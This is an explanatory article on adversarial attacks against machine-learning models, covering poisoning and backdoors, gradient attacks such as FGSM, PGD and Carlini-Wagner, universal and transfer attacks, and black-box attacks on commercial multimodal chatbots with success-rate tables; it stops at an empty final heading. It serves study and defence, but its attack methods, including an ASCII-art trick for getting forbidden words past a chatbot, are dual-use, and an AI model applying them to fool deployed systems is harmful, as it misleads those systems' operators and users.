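# Adversarial attacks on machine learning: why small changes to data are hard to detect

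## What adversarial attacks on machine learning are

An adversarial attack on machine learning is a deliberate change to data that makes a model err in a way the attacker chose. The attacker may alter an input to a trained model or tamper with the examples used to train it. Many of these changes are too faint or too thinly spread for people to notice or simple checks to detect.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with the usual illustration, a picture of a panda. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, labels the picture correctly but mislabels a second picture that looks identical to the human eye. Researchers call the second picture an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that a trained model gets it wrong. The perturbation is the difference between the altered input and the original.

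### A classifier, its loss and its gradient

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. Take a picture of only three pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a model that computes

score = 2x₁ − 2x₂ + 2x₃ − 2.1

and answers "panda" when the score is positive. Its parameters are 2, −2, 2 and −2.1. The picture (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) has a score of 0.1, so the answer is "panda", though narrowly. A real image network chains together a great many such sums, with simple nonlinear steps in between, and can have millions of parameters.

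The loss is a number that measures how bad an answer is, given the correct label. For a true panda, one common choice is log(1 + e^(−score)), which is close to 0 when the score is high and grows as the score falls. Here it is 0.64. Training means choosing parameters that make the total loss small over the training set, a collection of examples with known labels. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes when each number is changed slightly and the others are held fixed. During training, the pictures stay fixed and the algorithm uses the gradient to move the parameters, a little at a time, in the direction that lowers the loss. Once the model is in use, the parameters no longer change and the model only computes answers for new inputs.

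An attacker who has the finished model can run the same calculation on the pixels. For the three-pixel panda, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is about (−0.95, 0.95, −0.95). Darkening the outer pixels and brightening the middle one therefore raises the loss. Shifting each pixel by 0.03 in these directions gives (0.47, 0.23, 0.77). The score drops to −0.08, and the answer is no longer "panda".

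The direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a model still labeled about half of them correctly. Perturbations about a sixteenth as large, computed for a particular model, made that model mislabel every digit.

### Evasion and poisoning

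An evasion attack targets a trained model through its inputs, as in the panda example. A poisoning attack adds or alters training data so that training produces a damaged model. Both exploit the assumption that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data, which *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) calls stationarity. This assumption fails when an attacker chooses the data.

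Spam filters provide an early and fairly clear example of poisoning. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter whose users retrain it on the mail they receive. The attack emails contained tens of thousands of ordinary words. The victim correctly marks these emails as spam, and after retraining, the filter treats the ordinary words as evidence of spam and starts to block legitimate mail. With 101 such messages in a training set of about 10,000, most users would have gained nothing from using the filter.

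Every label in that attack was correct, so it fits what researchers now call clean-label poisoning, in which every injected record carries a label that looks correct to a person. The injection was small as a share of messages, at 1%, but large in words. Nelson and colleagues note that at 2% of the messages, the attack emails held more than six times as many words as the whole original data set. A check on message length would have caught the attack even though a check on message counts would have missed it.

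A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Poisoning is the usual way to plant one. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the idea to a 2017 attack called BadNets. The attackers put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels to a class of the attackers' choice. After training, the model gave that label to any image with the patch. A backdoored model behaves normally without the trigger, so an ordinary accuracy test may not reveal the backdoor.

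### Four questions about the attacker

A claim that a system resists attack means little without a description of the attacker. Security researchers call this description a threat model. It covers what the attacker wants, what they know, and what they can change and by how much.

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field's first decade, sort attackers' goals by the harm done. An integrity violation gets something past a system that otherwise works as usual, as when one piece of malware passes a scanner. An availability violation makes the system unusable for its legitimate users, as happened to SpamBayes. Privacy attacks extract information from a model, usually by querying it, and need no disguised data. Goals also differ in how specific the error must be. Some attackers need only a wrong label, while others need a particular one, such as a stop sign classified as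 a speed-limit sign. Much of the literature calls the more specific kind "targeted", but Biggio and Roli use that word for attacks on particular inputs or users, so its meaning depends on the paper.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and, by NIST's definition, its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. "Grey-box" covers the many cases in between. Few real attackers have white-box access, but researchers assume it to test the worst case. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces.

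Black-box attackers, who cannot see inside the target model, can send it inputs, record its answers, train a substitute model on those answers and compute adversarial examples against the substitute. This works because of transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Transfer can be partial. In the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, examples made for one small network misled a similar, smaller one about 20% of the time, while stronger random noise did not mislead it at all. Biggio and Roli object to the idea of an attacker with "zero knowledge", because anyone attacking an animal classifier, for example, knows that its inputs are pixels and that it learned from pictures of animals.

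Attackers outside the laboratory may use simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without optimisation.

The source of the data determines what an attacker can change. A person who submits files to a malware-analysis service controls the files but not their labels, which come from antivirus signatures or other outside methods. A backdoor attacker typically needs both influence over the training data and a later chance to put the trigger into an input.

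The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make under a stated measure of size. A sensible attacker uses the whole budget to get a confident error, rather than making the smallest change that works. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) explains that a slight adjustment of the decision threshold defeats an input that has only just crossed it. For this reason, Biggio and Roli want defenders to plot accuracy against a growing budget. The plot can also show whether a model that is more accurate on clean data becomes less accurate than another as the budget grows. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still handles correctly under the worst change within a given budget.

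### Measuring the size of a change

A norm measures the size of a change, and three are commonly used for pictures. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and the ℓ0 norm is the number of values changed. The table gives all three norms for two alterations of the three-pixel panda, each of which lowers its score to −0.08.

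| Change to (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (−0.03, +0.03, −0.03) | 0.03 | 0.052 | 3 |
| (0, +0.09, 0) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 |

The upper row shows a global perturbation, which changes nearly every part of the input slightly. The lower row shows a local perturbation, which changes a small part a lot. Only the global change fits within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, and only the local change fits within an ℓ0 budget of one pixel. Biggio and Roli observe that slight changes to all pixels look like blurring, while large changes to a few look like grains of salt and pepper.

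The contrast is mild with three pixels, but it grows quickly with more. A standard picture of a handwritten digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If a model adds them up with weights of equal magnitude, shifting every pixel by 0.001 in the right direction moves the score as far as shifting a single pixel by 0.784, which is most of the way from black to white. Global perturbations are hard to see largely because each pixel contributes almost nothing to the change in score, but the contributions all add up in the same direction.

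The norms also scale differently with image size. Shifting every pixel value by 0.03 gives a change with an ℓ∞ size of 0.03 in any image, but its ℓ2 length is 0.84 for the digit and about 11.6 for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. A reported ε therefore cannot be interpreted without the norm, the image size and the brightness scale.

### What "small" means without a picture

A change to malware need not be faint, because nobody looks at the bytes of a program, but it has to leave the program working. For example, Biggio and Roli describe inserting code that never executes, which alters what a scanner measures without affecting the malicious function. Biggio and colleagues treat removing content from a malicious PDF as infeasible, so their attacker can only add content, and an addition may change several measured features at once. A perturbation computed on the features alone may well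 not correspond to any working file.

Text has no equivalent of a 0.03 change in brightness, since a word either changes or it does not. The altered sentence must instead keep its meaning, or at least its use to the attacker. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) model each change as a cost to the spammer, who will not edit a message so much that it no longer sells the product. The number of changed characters can be a very poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack on chatbots that draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters, which changes the string completely but keeps the meaning.

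An adversarial change to a recording of speech must leave a listener hearing the same words. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner that produces a waveform very similar to an existing recording, but that a speech-recognition model transcribes as any text the attacker chooses. Norms apply more naturally to sound than to text or programs because sound, like brightness, is continuous.

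### Detectors and their two error rates

A detector is a procedure that flags data as probably altered. Biggio and Roli describe a simple one for the vision system of a humanoid robot, the iCub. It rejected any image whose internal representation in the network was far from those of the training images. This helped against small perturbations but caused some extra mistakes on clean images. It failed against larger perturbations because the representations of the altered images became indistinguishable from those of the attacker's target class, even though the pictures still looked nothing like that class.

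Researchers measure a detector's performance by its true positive rate, the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of clean data it flags. If a detector flags 180 of 200 altered images and 50 of 1,000 clean ones, the rates are 90% and 5%. Judging a detector takes both rates, since one that flags everything has a true positive rate of 100%.

Most detectors compute a suspicion score and compare it with a threshold. Moving the threshold to catch more attacks also flags more legitimate inputs. Spam filters have the same trade-off, so in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek held every filter's false positive rate at 10% and compared how much spam each one missed.

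### From spam filters to a common vocabulary

Spammers were evading filters before researchers had a theory of evasion. In early 2004 John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, described an experiment on his own mail. According to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself the same message 10,000 times with random words added, and trained an "evil" filter on the messages that got through. Dalvi and colleagues formalised the contest that year as a game between a classifier and an adversary who each know the other's position exactly. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly. In their 2005 experiments, adding 150 or fewer "good words", chosen from public text without any feedback, got half of the blocked spam past either of two filters. When the attacker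 could send test messages, 30 words were enough. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam.

Those filters were linear, meaning that they added up a weight for each word. As late as 2013, some researchers hoped that nonlinear models would be harder to evade, and one team reported that its most aggressive evasion succeeded on only 0.025% of malicious PDF files. Biggio and colleagues attributed the low success rate to the attack. They followed the gradient of the classifier's score, while limiting how far the altered file could be from the original, and evaded both nonlinear support vector machines (a standard type of classifier) and neural networks. Even this early gradient attack included an optional term that pulled the altered file towards regions dense with legitimate files, so that it would look typical as well as cross the classifier's boundary.

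Szegedy and colleagues reached a similar method in the same year while trying to understand what image networks had learned. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's answer. For every network and every image they tried, they found an altered version that was hard to tell from the original. On a set of 64 photographs, the average distortion was about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. They coined the term "adversarial examples" for these altered images. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described the changes as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations".

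The field then grew very fast, and its terminology became inconsistent. NIST's taxonomy, whose current edition (AI 100-2 E2025) dates from March 2025, is an attempt to standardize it. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and it gives each kind an identifier. In June 2025, NIST reported an error on page x, where the index of these identifiers begins. Older papers use different terms. Barreno and colleagues' "causative" attacks are now called poisoning, and most of their "exploratory" attacks are now called evasion or privacy attacks.

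## Computing a small change that alters a model's answer

The three-pixel panda changed label after a shift of 0.03 per pixel. Much smaller shifts are usually enough to change a photograph's label, because a photograph contains far more values. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue brightness.

### Why many tiny changes add up

A linear model computes score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b, where each weight wᵢ sets how much the value xᵢ counts. Suppose an attacker can change each value by at most ε and wants a lower score. Subtracting ε from every value with a positive weight and adding ε to every value with a negative weight produces the largest possible drop. Each change lowers the score by ε|wᵢ|, so the score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

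If every weight has a size of 0.01 and ε is 1/255, one brightness level in an ordinary image file, the shift is 0.01 × 150,528 / 255, or about 5.9. If the model turns its score into a probability with the usual formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), a shift of 5.9 can take the model from 95% confident in "panda" to 95% confident in "not panda".

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical total is √n times a single contribution instead of n times. The square root of 150,528 is about 388, so the noise typically moves the score by 0.015, and the directed change moves it 388 times as far. This ratio is largest when the weights are equal, and falls to about 310 when they follow a bell curve around zero.

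Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument in 2014 and tested it on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. At ε = 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%. ε had to be large because each digit image has only 784 pixel values.

Training neural networks on digits with random noise added did not protect them from the attack. These networks still misclassified at least 86% of the attacked digits, about as many as a network without such training. A network trained on adversarial examples misclassified 17.9%.

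### One step along the gradient

A neural network is not linear, but its gradient gives the best linear approximation close to a particular input. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the gradient as if it were a list of weights. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and J the loss. All of these stay fixed, as does ε. The formula gives the change that would raise the loss most if the loss were exactly linear within the budget. To get one particular wrong answer, the attacker uses the loss for that answer and subtracts instead of adding. The method needs only one gradient calculation. It makes no attempt to find the smallest change, since nearly every value moves by the full ε.

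This method produced the well-known panda example. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, classified the original photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After a change with ε = 0.007, it classified the picture as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. That ε matches the smallest step of an 8-bit image on the scale that GoogLeNet uses internally. According to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, the change was made to 32-bit numbers and was too small to alter the 8-bit version of the picture. If so, saving the altered picture as an ordinary image file would have erased the change, and GoogLeNet would have classified it as a panda again.

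With larger budgets, the method fooled most of the models in the 2014 tests. At ε = 0.25, a simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of digits, and a neural network misclassified 89.4% with an average confidence of 97.6%. At ε = 0.1, another network misclassified 87% of small colour photographs. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports an error rate of only about 63–69% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, for budgets between 2 and 32 brightness levels. Making the budget sixteen times as large therefore made the attack little more effective, probably because the gradient describes the loss accurately only near the starting image, and one long step can go beyond that region.

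### Many smaller steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient as it goes. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) writes each step as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y))),

where L is the loss, α is a small step size and Π is a projection that brings the result back within the budget. For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection simply clips each value. Take a pixel that starts at 0.50 with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01. Three upward steps bring it to 0.53. A fourth would bring it to 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53. If the gradient at that pixel later changes sign because the other pixels have moved, the pixel starts to come down again, a correction that FGSM cannot make.

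Like FGSM, projected gradient descent (PGD) raises the loss while keeping the model, the label and the budget ε fixed. (It is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.) The perturbation can be as large as ε, so its size is mostly the attacker's choice. Finding out how small a change would have been enough requires running the attack with different budgets.

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) ran such a search on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the Inception v3 network had classified correctly. The table gives the average ℓ∞ size of the smallest successful change, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 so that one brightness level is about 0.004. The averages cover successes only, and the success rate is in brackets.

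| Attack | Any wrong label | Randomly chosen wrong label | Least likely label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One gradient-sign step | 0.004 (100%) | 0.064 (2%) | none found (0%) |
| Repeated gradient-sign steps | 0.004 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |
| Carlini and Wagner's ℓ∞ attack | 0.004 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) | 0.01 (100%) |

Every method needed a change of about one brightness level to cause some error. The methods differed when the attacker wanted a particular label, which a single step almost never produced.

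### Searching for the smallest change

FGSM and PGD fix the budget and make the answer as wrong as possible. Carlini and Wagner fixed the wrong answer and looked for the smallest change that produces it. For a target label t, they minimise

‖δ‖ₚ + c · f(x + δ),

while keeping every pixel of x + δ between black and white. Here δ is the perturbation, ‖δ‖ₚ is its size in the chosen norm (squared in the ℓ2 version), and f is a penalty that reaches zero once the model answers t. The image, the target and the model stay fixed.

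They tried seven penalties and chose one that uses the logits, the raw scores that a network computes for each label before turning them into probabilities. The penalty is the highest logit among the other labels minus the logit of the target label t, and it stops at zero. If "panda" has the highest logit, 9, and the target "gibbon" has 4, the penalty is 5. The penalty shrinks as the optimiser changes the pixels. Once the two logits are equal, only the size term is left, so the optimiser works on making the perturbation smaller. An attacker who wants a confident error can let the penalty fall to −κ instead of stopping at zero, so that the optimiser keeps pushing until the target's logit exceeds every other by κ.

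The constant c sets the weight of the penalty relative to the size of the change. If c is too small, the image barely changes and the attack fails, but if it is too large, the optimiser changes the label without keeping the perturbation small. Carlini and Wagner use a modified binary search to find the smallest c that works. The worst of the seven penalties, the ordinary training loss that earlier researchers had used, gave perturbations about three times as large as the best.

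With a randomly chosen target, the average ℓ2 size of the change on ImageNet was 0.96. Spread over the 268,203 values of a 299 × 299 colour picture, this is a root-mean-square change of less than half a brightness level. On handwritten digits the average was 1.76 over only 784 values, a root-mean-square change of 16 levels. The networks differ, so this is not a clean test, but the contrast fits the linear calculation, in which each value has to change less when there are more of them. The ℓ0 version of the attack, which makes a local change, altered 410 of the 89,401 pixels.

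These perturbations also work when saved in real image files. Carlini and Wagner rounded every value to a whole brightness level before counting an attack as a success, a step that most earlier work had skipped.

The three new attacks were designed mainly to test defensive distillation, a defence that had reportedly cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. All three succeeded every time. The defence had made the network's output probabilities so extreme that the gradients were rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, which left several of the older attacks with no direction to follow. The adversarial examples still existed, so a failed attack is weak evidence that no small change alters the model's answer.

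### One perturbation for most images

All of these methods compute a new perturbation for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation v that changes a network's answer on most images. They set a limit ξ on the size of v and a target for the fooling rate, the share of images whose label changes.

The algorithm starts with a change v = 0 and goes through a set of training images. If the current v already changes an image's label, the algorithm moves on. If not, it finds the shortest addition to v that pushes the image across the decision boundary, the surface where the model's answer changes. It adds the result to v and shrinks v if it exceeds the size limit. It repeats the pass until v changes the labels of enough images. The network and the limit stay fixed throughout. The algorithm minimises the length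 of each addition, so the final v is small but not the smallest possible.

With an ℓ∞ limit of 10 brightness levels out of 255, the perturbations changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new photographs, depending on which of six networks they targeted. This limit is ten times the single level that was enough to fool Inception v3, but the attacker computes v only once and then adds it to each picture. A perturbation computed from just 500 training images, fewer than one per category, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images.

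At an ℓ2 length of 2,000, about 4% of the length of an average image, the universal perturbation changed 85% of labels on one network, while random noise of the same length changed 10%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then recorded the shortest route to the decision boundary from many images and found that most of these routes lay close to a small set of shared directions. A random combination of 100 of these directions fooled the network on 38% of images. The directions in which a small change alters the label are thus largely the same from one image to the next, which is why one perturbation works on most of them.

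Running the algorithm on the same images in a different order produced a clearly different perturbation, so a defender cannot simply look for a single one. Further training on perturbed images lowered the fooling rate for one network from 94% to 76%, but repeating the process did not lower it further.

### Why models have this weakness

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable to small changes because they are nearly linear. Designers build networks from parts that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train, so many small changes to an input can add up to a large change in the output, much as they do in a linear model. The success of a one-step attack supports this view, as does a measurement by Carlini and Wagner. They moved in a straight line from an original image to its adversarial version and found that the target's logit changed almost linearly,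 with a correlation above 0.9.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption more directly. Many networks are made up of linear pieces joined at creases, and the paper's method finds every crease along a line. An image and its FGSM version did not lie on the same piece, and there were more creases in the FGSM direction than in random ones. The paper concludes that this "falsifies the fundamental assumption" of the linear explanation, which seems too strong. A path can cross many creases and still climb fairly steadily, so both measurements can be right. But the one-step attack failed 98% of the time when the attacker wanted a particular label, which would not have happened if the network were truly linear within the budget.

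A second group of explanations relies on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. On the surface of a ball in 150,528 dimensions, about 95% of the points lie within roughly half a percent of the radius from any given plane through the centre. If a decision boundary ran along such a plane, a small change could move nearly every input across it, and adversarial examples would be hard to avoid whatever the model had learned. However, photographs are not spread evenly through their space, and Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) object in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such theories often fail to capture what happens in practice.

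"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" attributes these errors to patterns in the data. It defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, which means it helps predict the label. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. Suppose every panda photograph contained a faint stripe pattern that brightened certain pixels by 0.01, and every gibbon photograph contained a pattern that darkened the same pixels by 0.01. The pattern would predict the label perfectly, but a change of 0.02 would flip it. Because training rewards accuracy, a network would use the stripes as readily as ears or fur.

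To show that real data contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues slightly perturbed each photograph in a training set until a standard network assigned it to a different class. They then labelled each photograph with that class, so a picture that a person would recognise as a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these seemingly mislabelled pictures still did well on ordinary photographs with correct labels, so the perturbations must have contained real information about cats. This also explains transfer, since separately trained models are likely to pick up the same patterns.

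This result does not cover every adversarial example. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) retrained the attacked network four times from different random starting points and checked whether each perturbation also changed the new copies' answers. Many of the smallest perturbations did not. Crawford and colleagues call these "adversarial bugs", weaknesses specific to one set of parameters. When the attacks could make larger changes, most used predictive features.

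The difference matters for detecting altered inputs. Crawford and colleagues applied slight rotations, crops and colour shifts to both kinds of example, made at ε = 16/255. Examples from an ordinary PGD attack kept the attacker's label 95% of the time, while those deliberately made not to transfer went back to the correct label 86% of the time. So an example that works only on one model may also be fragile, while one built on shared features still works after ordinary image handling.

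These explanations are more compatible than their titles suggest. Near-linearity explains how small changes add up, and predictive features explain why changes in certain directions work across different models. The geometric arguments are more general, but they are less useful for predicting which directions an attacker will find.

### Attacks without the model's parameters

A black-box attacker cannot compute a model's gradient, but can estimate it from the model's answers. Suppose the three-pixel panda model returned its score. Raising the first pixel by 0.01 would raise the score by 0.02, which shows that the first weight is 2. Estimating one gradient this way for a photograph would take 150,528 queries, one for each value, so practical methods change many values at once and need far fewer. When a model returns only a label, the attacker can start from a picture that already gets the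 wrong answer and move it gradually towards the original, using each reply to stay on the wrong side of the boundary. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists methods of both sorts, including ZOO, which uses scores, and Boundary Attack, which uses labels.

Repeated queries cost money and can attract attention. Transfer avoids these queries if the attacker uses public models as substitutes, or surrogates, instead of training one on the target's answers. The universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues transferred fairly well, although nobody had designed them to. One computed for the VGG-19 network changed at least 53% of labels on each of five other networks. For other pairs of networks, the rate was as low as 39%.

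Getting one particular wrong answer to transfer is harder, since the perturbation has to push both models toward that same answer. Attackers improve their chances by optimising against several surrogates at once and by randomly cropping or recolouring the image at each step, so that the perturbation cannot depend on the quirks of one network. This filters out adversarial examples that exploit bugs and keeps those that use features the models share.

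### Attacks on multimodal models

Multimodal models, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, accept pictures as well as text. Typically, an image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, which a language model processes along with the user's words. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, that attacks mostly target the encoder because its errors carry through to every later step.

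The usual attack starts with two pictures, a source that people will see and a target that the model should describe instead. The attacker keeps both pictures and a set of public encoders fixed, and adjusts a perturbation to the source to minimise the distance between the encoders' outputs for the perturbed source and for the target. If the commercial model's own encoder represents images in a similar way, the model will describe the target when shown the perturbed source. Nie and colleagues found some evidence for this similarity when they compared the internal representations of public encoders with those of two open multimodal models, which strongly resembled each other in the later layers. When they amplified their perturbations, outlines of objects from the target picture appeared.

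The most recent tests cover models that were on the market in August 2026. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, allowed each value in an image to change by up to 16/255. They computed the altered images without using the models being tested, then sent 1,000 to each model. They compared their attack with earlier ones, including MPCAttack, from *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026). The table gives the success rates on commercial models.

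| Model | MPCAttack | Jia and colleagues' attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.1% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.5% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3% | 77.6% |
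| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

Open models did worse, with an average success rate of 86.3% across six of them, including 82.1% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 87.1% on InternVL3-78B.

Attackers can usually change what a model describes as the main subject of an image, but they can rarely dictate the whole description. In these tests, the attacked model writes a short caption for the altered image and another for the target, and GPT-4o rates how similar the two captions are. A rating of 0.5 or more counts as a success, which roughly means that the captions share a main subject. Two weak older attacks scored below 1% on the same commercial models, so chance matches are rare. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also tests a stricter threshold of 0.9. Its own attack, the best in the comparison, then succeeded on 3.3% of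 images with GPT-5.2, 3.8% with GPT-5.4 and 12.1% with Claude Opus 4.6. The highest rate was 15.0%, on the version of Opus 4.6 that reasons before it answers.

A larger budget makes an attack much more likely to succeed. On six commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, the attack by Nie and colleagues succeeded 81.4% of the time at 16/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. Even the smallest of these budgets is several times what Carlini and Wagner needed to produce a chosen label with full access to a much older network. Black-box attackers need larger changes because they know less about the model, and larger changes are easier for people and detectors to notice.

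Attacks have improved quickly. Nie and colleagues compared their new method with two published in 2025, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, on ten commercial models, using the same surrogates and 16/255 budget for all three. M-Attack averaged 36.2%, FOA-Attack 44.0%, and the new method 77.1%. A robustness figure for a commercial model can therefore go out of date within a year even if the model doesn't change.

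Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on the images, the surrogates and the scoring rule. In the tests by Jia and colleagues, M-Attack succeeded on 56.9% of images against the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, which used different photographs, reports a success rate of 3.5% for the same attack on the same model.

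Querying the target model seems to add little once changes computed on another model transfer well. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) covered parts of a picture and recorded how a model's description changed, to find the regions its answer depended on, then concentrated the perturbation there. Their best success rate on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 93% when they queried only a separate open model, and 97% when they put a limited number of queries to the target itself. The root-mean-square size of their changes stayed below about 8 brightness levels.

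Longer reasoning and image filters give little protection against these attacks. Asking GPT-5.5 to reason at length raised the success rate of Nie and colleagues' attack from 64% to 70%, probably because the reasoning starts from an incorrect encoding of the image. In a smaller test with 100 images per model, JPEG compression lowered the average success rate of Jia and colleagues' attack on six commercial models only from 85.5% to 80.3%. The strongest of the six filters they tried, a learned one called DISCO, still let 58.7% of attacks through.

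It is unclear whether newer models resist these attacks better. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found the small GPT-5 models more robust than the small GPT-4.1 models, and in the table the GPT-5.6 models did better than GPT-5.5, but Gemini 3.7 Flash did slightly worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash. A different attack, in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), succeeded on 69.2% of images against Claude 4.6 and 76.5% against Claude 4.7.

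## Measuring whether the change can be noticed

Papers often describe an adversarial example as "nearly indistinguishable" from the original, as *Evaluating the Vulnerabilities in ML systems in terms of adversarial attacks* (2023) does. This description relies on comparing the two, which a defender can rarely do because the attacker delivers only the altered version. Whether a change is noticed also depends on how the data is checked, since people miss many changes that a statistical test can find.

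### What viewers notice

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked 330 people to pick out altered photographs of birds. Each participant first saw examples of clean and altered pictures, then judged 50 images. These were ten photographs in five versions each, one clean and four altered with an ε of 1, 2, 4 or 8 levels out of 255. Participants nearly always missed the smallest change. They flagged most images at 4 levels and more than 80% at 8.

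When the attacker knew the model, a change of one level cut the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 network on these birds from 73.7% to 0.15%.

The detection rates probably overstate how well viewers could see the changes. Four fifths of the images were altered, so anyone inclined to answer "altered" would have been right about many of them. Each photograph also appeared in five versions, so a viewer might have recognized an altered one by remembering a cleaner one.

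A newer attack on multimodal models was much harder to see. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), viewers who knew what to look for sorted 25 altered and 25 clean images. They flagged 42% of the altered images at a budget of 16 levels and 27.4% at 8. The bird study had found over 80% at 8 levels. Different pictures and instructions may explain part of the gap, but the attack itself probably matters too.

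A second test in the same paper compared four attacks at 16 levels. Ten people looked at 40 images and picked the 20 that seemed most altered. They picked 84% of the images from an attack called AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, and about 30% from each of two versions of M-Attack. All 40 images were altered and everyone had to pick half, so the average had to be about 50%. The figures therefore rank the attacks, but they do not measure how often a viewer would notice any of them unprompted.

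Attacks on robust networks are easier to see. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) points out that visible artefacts appear when an attacker has to fool such networks reliably. In *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?* (2020), Bonnet, Furon and Bas altered a photograph of a street sign so that networks classified it as a doormat. An invisible change, with a root-mean-square size of 0.32 levels, was enough to fool an ordinary network, but fooling one trained on adversarial examples took a plainly visible change of 6.91 levels.

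### Effects on human judgement

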